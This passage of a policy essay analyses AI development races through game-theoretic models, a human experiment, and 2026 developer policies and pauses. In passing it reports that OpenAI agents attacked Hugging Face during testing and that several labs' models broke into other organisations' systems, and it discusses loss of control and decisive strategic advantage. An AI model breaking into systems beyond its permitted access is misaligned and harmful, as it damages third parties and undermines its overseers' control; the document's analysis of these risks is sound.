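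*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the players race however large the catastrophe would be. For example, if the first system deployed has a 10% chance of ruining both sides, and each side is certain that the other will deploy if it doesn't, then each faces a 10% chance of ruin whatever it does. Because the risk is the same either way, only the advantage of being first affects the decision.

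The cancellation depends on believing that the rival will certainly deploy and that its system would be no safer. A government that could stop the rival, by treaty or sabotage, would again have to count the full harm of the catastrophe. A racer who thinks its own system is much safer than the rival's has a different reason to hurry, and both racers may believe this about their own systems.

### Letting the racers cooperate

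The most obvious thing missing from Armstrong's model is an agreement. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe companies that would all prefer a safer industry but fear being the only careful one. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that others betray, small gains for the betrayer, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

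These conditions correspond to the terms of an inequality. In a security dilemma, let *a* be how much better off a company is cooperating than cheating when its partner cooperates, and let *b* be how much worse off it is cooperating than cheating when its partner cheats. The company can expect to do better by cooperating when trust, the probability that its partner will cooperate, is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Shared gains and a small reward for betrayal increase *a*, while the other two conditions reduce *b*.

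In the earlier two-by-two table, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the threshold is 50%. An arrangement that exposed cheating within weeks might cut *b* to 0.25, which would lower the threshold to 20%. Askell and her co-authors recommend more outside oversight, joint research, stronger incentives to follow safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. Correcting false beliefs takes few resources and could help quite a lot, because a company that overestimates how recklessly its rivals behave will trust them too little.

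States may also be able to trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they don't build weapons. The deal needs no outside enforcer, since each side does better by keeping it. But if the rewards for being first are high, it works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

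### Safety research that invites more risk

In Armstrong's model, teams choose how careful to be with a technology that never changes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states.

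A safer technology can make this race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5% risk each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, each state immediately deploys the most powerful version it has.

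Making the most powerful version safer can greatly increase the total risk. At a 22% risk of disaster per deployment, with the example's other settings unchanged, neither state uses that version, and the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If researchers cut the risk to 15%, both states use it, a response economists call risk compensation, and the overall chance rises to about 16%. Further improvements lower the overall chance, but even at 5% per deployment it would still be slightly above 5%.

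This argument concerns partial progress and is strongest when rivals are only moderately hostile. Bitter enemies may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case any improvement reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make a powerful technology much safer. But the example assumes that states know the risks accurately. If states underestimate the risks and would deploy the technology anyway, safety research does not make them more likely to deploy it.

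The same paper also finds that a clear gap can be more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with cruder technology. The laggard gambles because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may hurry to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and one that falls too far behind gives up. Trying to extend a lead can therefore increase the danger before reducing it.

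### Races that go on

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms with no finish line. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from not at all to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's improves.

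Imagine that racing at full speed adds 20% a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of it. The results of Fudenberg and Koh then give three cases:

- If the risk is below 5% a year, two firms that start level with safety can't sustain permanent pacing, and both race.
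- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 10%, pacing can still sustain itself but all-out racing can't.

If both firms race instead of keeping to the speed of safety research, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster, so the firms will accept any risk below 5%. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 10 points of growth, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%.

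The middle case reproduces the security dilemma. The first is more worrying, because a 4% annual chance of catastrophe would horrify most people but wouldn't slow these firms, which count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to others, or if a law made them pay for it.

Safety research helps more in this model than in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where it can make a dangerous system just safe enough that someone is tempted to use it. Here it can reduce the delay that caution requires. If safety research moved at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, firms that wait for safety would give up less growth, so the thresholds would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

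Fudenberg and Koh find that information about rivals can help sustain pacing, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's conclusion. When firms can hide their newest models until release, rivals respond later and a cheat can build up a larger lead. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing would survive a delay of up to about one year if the risk were 5.5% a year, and nearly five years if it were 7%. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so what they learn about a rival can affect only how careful they are in that race, usually making them less careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms meet repeatedly, so they can also use the information to punish a cheat.

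Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with this, provided the rival learned what they found. Musk's suggestion that companies might continue research but withhold new capabilities from the public would make it worse. However, a weakness of the model is that it treats unreleased AI as harmless, when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

### An experiment with people

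Real people may not behave like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize.

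Unsafe choices also increased a winner's risk of losing all its earnings from the race. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The design resembles the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careless developers also move faster and bear the risk themselves.

The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict its choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. When a player was level with its opponent and had just played Safe, its odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

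The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

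Every participant had a rival, so without a comparison group of people developing alone, the experiment can't show how much competition itself reduced safety. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas the disaster in Armstrong's model harms everyone. The finding that people answer recklessness with recklessness is still useful, because it fits many other experiments on repeated games. It suggests that one visible breach could lead to others, though caution might spread in the same way.

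### When competition doesn't lower safety

In Armstrong's formula, a race is perfectly safe whenever the lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, *e*. Races can also become safer if safety work slows teams down less. If each unit of safety reduces a team's score by *k* instead of 1, the trailing team has to cut its safety by Δ/*k* to catch up, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*). At full enmity and with a lead of 0.3, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. If *k* is zero or negative, meaning that safety work doesn't slow a team down or even adds capability, every team chooses total safety regardless of enmity.

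Customers can make safety profitable even when it slows development. Askell and her co-authors write that in most industries, if buyers know how safe a product is and care about it, they pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it, and the maker's reputation suffers. A company that sells AI to hospitals has a strong reason to fix a model that gets doses wrong, because the hospitals will notice the errors and competitors will point them out.

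This works much less well for rare failures. Askell and colleagues point out that most buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as they can't judge the software that flies a plane. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance each year of doing something catastrophic, its sales will look the same as a harmless model's until the catastrophe happens. Buyers may also be happy with a product that hurts someone else. A police force may like a facial recognition system that intrudes on everyone who walks past the camera. Microsoft asked for regulation of this technology because companies had little commercial reason to prevent its misuse.

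Liability law is meant to deal with this kind of harm, and the two-team race can include it by making a winner that causes a disaster pay a penalty *f*, measured in units of the prize. By the same comparison as before, the leader can now choose a safety of (Δ + *f* + *f*Δ)/(*e* + *f*), up to a maximum of 1. The leader can be safer partly because the penalty also makes its rival less willing to win by cutting safety. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, a penalty half the size of the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 37%. A penalty equal to the prize cuts it to 20%, and one of two and a third times the prize eliminates it.

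Liability is better suited to harms that a company could survive and compensate, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no court would remain after a disaster that kills everyone. Insurance could extend liability to larger harms if insurers inspected the models they covered, but they would have little past experience to help them price a catastrophe.

The prize for winning may also be smaller than Armstrong assumed. Askell and her co-authors note that companies which enter a market later often do better, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. A developer that could take a rival's customers six months after the rival's launch would have less reason to skip a three-month safety test. However, even if no developer can win outright, they can still feel pressure to hurry if staying ahead brings in money or talent.

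Commercial pressure is likely to produce some kinds of safety work and neglect others. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so rivals will compete to build one. But customers would not pay extra for a developer to hold back a finished model for three months and look for dangerous behaviour they may never encounter. If a rival is about to release its own model, the developer has a strong reason to stop the search early, unless a regulator or a court gives it another reason to wait.

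## What AI developers have done under competition

Companies rarely publish their internal test schedules, so outsiders can't see directly whether a developer with a rival close behind stops looking for dangerous behaviour too early. They have to judge from companies' written policies, a few press reports, and the times a company stopped work or held a model back. The policies suggest that competition weakens caution, while the pauses at first seem to show the opposite.

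### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

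Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, much like the security dilemma. It argued that if a single developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it said "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

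The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a team of experts make a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more of the ways someone might misuse it. It recommends that all developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal them, which would probably require level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

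An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

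Neither commitment applies in an ordinary close race, where a competitor is level with Anthropic and less careful. One such competitor releases Anthropic from both, even if all the others are cautious. In the race models, a leader's caution depends on its lead, and Anthropic has written that dependence into its policy. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained the appendix.

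Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved towards promoting competitiveness, and a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. RAND calls its highest security level "currently not possible".

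Even a monopolist would face that last problem, since nobody knows how to provide the security needed. But a monopolist could wait until someone invented it, as the old pledge required. Competition makes waiting harder because rivals can move ahead in the meantime.

The new policy is weaker in some respects, but it now requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts to review it publicly in some circumstances. Anthropic could always have revoked the pledge by rewriting the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

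### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, it also requires safeguards during development.

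OpenAI attached four conditions. It would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's model will already explain to anyone how to attack a water company's computers. If OpenAI's model did the same, it might add little to the overall risk, because attackers could already use the rival's. OpenAI could then relax its safeguard and still meet the condition, and a third company could cite OpenAI's model to justify relaxing its own. The fourth condition requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, but allows the difference to be small.

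Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. The clause permits weaker safeguards, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any. The rest of the 2025 revision was mixed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of the company, found the new framework "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it covered the risk of misaligned models in use inside OpenAI. The critic also thought the framework was a weak commitment because it said too little about how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

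The Decoder noted at the time that the revision also followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If the reports are accurate, they are more direct evidence than the clause because they describe what the company did, though they don't establish why. OpenAI said in the same update that it now improved models more often and had built automated tests to keep up. An automated test can do in a day what once took a team several weeks, so a short review may be as thorough as a long one, but it may also leave too little time to investigate an odd result. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what the testers had planned and what they left out.

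### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition, also grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

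Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety. These grades came before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before the pauses of 2026.

Everyone received low marks, as the safety claim would predict, but that would also be expected if nobody yet knew how to control such systems, with or without a race. The ranking doesn't fit a simple version of the claim, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely for customers and still did best. They may have more money for safety work, or publish more of what they do, which helps in an index that relies largely on public documents. A better comparison would need developers who faced little competition, and the index had none to grade.

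### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's case, the July attack on Hugging Face, had the clearest effect on a company's plans.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. On 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that one kind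 of training was paused for two weeks. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computation, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). With a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the amount of monitored work by about a sixth. A company can try to catch up after a pause, but monitoring uses the extra computation for as long as it continues.

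The August pause also shows that a written policy can restrain a company in a race. OpenAI's own framework, which also contains the clause about rivals, required safeguards during development for a model that might be Critical. OpenAI paused even though it could have called the evidence about Astra too uncertain to act on.

OpenAI stopped again in September, suspending training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after another incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a near loss of control over its model"). Late that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its own researchers considered unsafe. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back. By then, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed two other models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company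 was releasing other models while it held Astra back.

OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to slow down as well as a safety one. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause together with rival labs. At the time, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause frees chips for paying customers, so it costs less when chips are scarce and may even bring in money.

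Two other companies paused or delayed work after their own incidents. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but had implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay in November

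Anthropic's latest delay differs from these because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

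A few weeks earlier, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if the whole company stopped work for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay puts Anthropic at some disadvantage to its rivals, but AI progress remains fast by the standards of 2025.

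The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether even this much is certain. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. According to the post, Anthropic had already disclosed, in its share prospectus of 26 October, a delay of more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

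The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because Anthropic had a legal reason not to exaggerate in it. Investors didn't seem to mind Amodei's announcement. The shares rose 15.9% that day, though *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the stock was also joining a major index, so index funds had to buy it.

The same post describes a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, which probably gave up much of its lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice. The new measures are also easy to reverse. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI"), Anthropic presents them as experiments rather than permanent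 commitments, though it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") adds that OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The company was therefore willing to stop, at least for 11 days, without any assurance that its rivals would too.

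The table compares the main cases in which a company explained its reasons.

| Date | Company | What it gave up or held back | Reason it stated | Competitors in its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguard requirements that don't depend on rivals | Another developer might release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes, but no company by name |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front; thresholds were unclear and government action slow | Yes, but no company by name |
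| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some frontier training | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | Not among these two reasons |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Eleven days of training and testing its most capable models | Safety and security work | In November, when it described the cost |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | Not in its November statement |
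| November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks of pretraining | Better security and alignment, with no specific incident | American and Chinese developers, as a measure of the cost |

Companies cite competitors to explain why they won't bind themselves, or to show how much they give up by taking a precaution. Both serve their interests, because blaming a rival sounds better than admitting that a safeguard was too expensive, and a company sounds more sincere when its sacrifice seems large. The right-hand column is therefore weak evidence of what motivated them.

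### Whether competition was the cause

A company may sincerely pause after an incident that competition caused, so the pause doesn't show that competition is harmless. Suppose a company would test a model for ten weeks if it had no rivals, but tests it for four because a competitor is about to launch. The model then attacks someone, and the company stops for two weeks to repair its safeguards. An outsider sees the two-week pause but not the six weeks of testing the company skipped.

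Several companies could have had similar accidents without being in a hurry. Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" during testing by an outside firm, KTVU reports. A government laboratory with no rivals and plenty of time could also misconfigure a test. If haste was the cause, the records should contain evidence of it, such as a cancelled check or an engineer's request for another week that was refused because of a launch date. If nobody had thought of the check, error is a better explanation than haste.

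Competition and cost are harder to separate, because a rival's progress is part of what makes delay costly, but the timing of cuts to precautions can help distinguish them. A company that cuts precautions because of competition is likely to cut most when a rival is close or about to release a model, and to become more careful as its lead grows. If it is only saving money, it is likely to cut the same precautions whenever they become expensive, even with no rival nearby. Comparing twenty planned and completed test schedules with the launch dates of competing models would provide better evidence than policy documents.

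Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to advance the next one. A rule requiring every American developer to wait would be another test of whether competition prevents restraint. Each company would still lose the time, but the rule would remove most of the disadvantage against American rivals. If companies that had refused to wait alone then supported the rule and followed it, competition at home had probably stopped them before. Companies that still resisted might be worried about the lost time or about China, or unconvinced that waiting makes anyone safer.

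The last possibility, that beliefs about risk changed, is the easiest to check in Anthropic's case. A company that dropped a safeguard because it no longer thought the danger serious would presumably stop recommending it to others, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge and still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry. It did change its mind about how clearly anyone can tell when a model has become dangerous, and about how soon governments would act. Its concern about competitors explains why it would treat a safeguard as right for everyone but optional for itself, and those changes of mind don't. The February revision is therefore the strongest evidence so far that competition weakened a precaution, although the precaution was a promise about future models and Anthropic hadn't yet used the freedom the revision gave it.

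The pauses don't contradict this. All those of known length lasted between 11 days and about four months, and American rivals are usually a few months apart. Competition may allow companies to pause briefly but not for a year. The pauses may also have been short because the problems were quick to fix. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because it had no announced release date in November.

Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. If a rival releases a much stronger model in December and Anthropic starts training on schedule with its security work unfinished, competition will be the likely explanation. If Anthropic waits even though it is losing ground, that would be better evidence of restraint under competition than any pause after an accident. To draw either conclusion, someone outside the company would have to know how much of the security work was finished.

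## What a lead is worth and what restraint would cost

Anthropic's six-week delay would matter little if it only gave rivals six weeks of extra sales, but enormously if the first developer to reach some level of capability could keep everyone else from ever reaching it. Many people who argue about racing disagree about which case describes AI, and so about how much a company or country gives up by slowing down alone.

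### How a lead could become permanent

The most extreme lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer has one if its technology and other resources put it far enough ahead to take control of the world. Bostrom thought the chance of this depended largely on how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took decades, rivals a few months behind would keep up, but if it took weeks, the leader might complete the transition before they began it.

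AI that speeds up AI research could have this effect because more progress would happen each month. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, so a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points. If automated research made both sides progress ten times as fast, a rival that stayed seven months behind would trail by about 80 points. That is roughly three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

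The lead, measured in months, could also grow, since a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers. The evidence for this is modest so far. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) described the gains from AI-assisted research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though they would probably grow within a few years. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. This is further evidence, but the estimate covers only one company, and its rivals may have sped up too.

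The need to run experiments could limit the acceleration. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for the chips. If a ten-week project includes six weeks of waiting for experiments to run, doing the remaining work ten times faster only shortens the project to 6.4 weeks.

A large lead in AI might not bring a military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive one. The leap in capability must be sudden, because otherwise other states could keep pace or interfere in time. The new system must also defeat nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can threaten terrible damage to a much stronger enemy, so a superintelligence would have to find the submarines, stop the missiles or disable the people and computers that launch them.

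### Why a lead might matter much less

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates invention from innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor, and diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt the product and change how they work. Narayanan points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. If a hospital needs eight years to reorganise around AI, it hardly matters whether the model it starts with is seven months old.

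The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies this to national power in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was answering a May 2026 Anthropic paper, which claimed that a regime could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He reports similarly slow timelines for more than ten general-purpose technologies.

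Ding also doubts that China would overtake the United States if Chinese models became equally good. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. Even a small team building software with AI has to adjust. Three OpenAI engineers who set out to make a product without writing any code themselves for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

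Models may also be too easy to replace for anyone to profit for long from having the best one. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), denied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was an AI arms race. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounted for only about 1% of the US Defense Department's budget, and that the real contest was over which organisations could adopt AI well. His objection works against the claim that two armies are outspending each other on AI weapons, but less well against the claim that companies are racing, because their hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending don't appear in any defence budget. Scharre still warned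 that armies might cut corners on testing merely because they believed they were in an arms race.

Slow diffusion can still lead to dominance. In an extract from his article that CNAS (2021) posted, Scharre writes that Europe's economic advantages turned into military power, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. But that took generations, and it depended on how widely a country used its machines. A country could still gain this kind of lead after losing a few months at the frontier, if it used that time to get AI into its factories.

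The main weakness of the diffusion view is that it relies on technologies that people had to install, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the installing itself. Ding allows that self-improving AI might spread faster, but a reader commenting on his essay complained that Ding hardly takes the possibility seriously. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

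Cyberwarfare is the clearest exception to slow adoption. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there, because cyberwarfare needs no trucks, factories or supply lines. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need an army to reorganise first. Although history is a good guide to how long AI will take to change hospitals and most of an army, it is a poor guide to what the first user of a much stronger hacking system could do.

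### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman named their paper after proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress had recommended such a programme in November 2024. They accept the assumptions behind these proposals, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. If so, they argue, the race is likely to end in one of three disasters.

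**War.** Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, think a rival might attack the leader's data centres before the project finished. The rival would fear losing its nuclear deterrent and might hope to keep the war limited. Protecting the research from spies would make it harder for the rival to keep up, but would also give it more reason to attack. A rival might not attack if it were confident of winning the race, but it would have that confidence only if the race were so close that nobody had time to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

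If a country lost control of a system able to defeat every army, the system would be as dangerous to that country as to its enemies. The sudden leap in capability that makes the system decisive also leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may not work on something so much more capable.

**Tyranny.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over other countries. That would make a coup much easier, so Americans who want to win the race to protect democracy could end up losing their own.

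Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma (also called a security dilemma). They assign a state a value of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They therefore think inspections "could be far from perfect".

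The numbers are based on very high risks, however. Suppose a government scores safety from its enemies as 1, and both defeat and any of the three disasters as 0. Let *r* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster. Building it alone is worth 1 − *r*. If both sides race and are equally likely to finish first, racing is worth (1 − *r*)/2. The government should hold back only if it thinks its rival will hold back with a probability above (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

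| Chance that building it ends in disaster | Trust needed before holding back |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 27% | 57% |
| 10% | 82% |

The top row shows Katzke and Futerman's payoffs divided by ten. They don't claim that the risk is 80%, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. If each of the three disasters had a 10% chance of happening, provided the earlier ones had not, the total risk would be about 27%, and a government would need to be 57% sure that its rival would hold back.

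The trap therefore weakens when the risks are moderate, but doesn't disappear. Both governments still prefer joint restraint, but each needs much better evidence that the other is complying. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, so it builds. An agreement would have to bring that 20% below 10% to change the decision.

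The argument also depends on states wanting only to be safe, and American officials who talk about winning may want dominance too. A government that values dominance 20% more than safety will race whenever the risk is below about 17%, even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to examine when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

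The case for racing is strongest when a lead would bring large gains but not a decisive advantage, and the risk of disaster is modest. Katzke and Futerman offer less argument against racing in this case. They accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and they describe this as the dominant view in American politics. But the two aims are hard to separate in practice, because the company that trains the best coding model this year may be taking the next step towards superintelligence.

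### How far ahead the leader is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because some compare countries, while others compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Besides Epoch AI's index, the main estimates come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), by a US government testing centre; a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which NDTV reports; and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which War on the Rocks describes.

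| Comparison | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average | Combined benchmark scores, by release date |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 (NIST) | About 8 months | A US government set of benchmarks |
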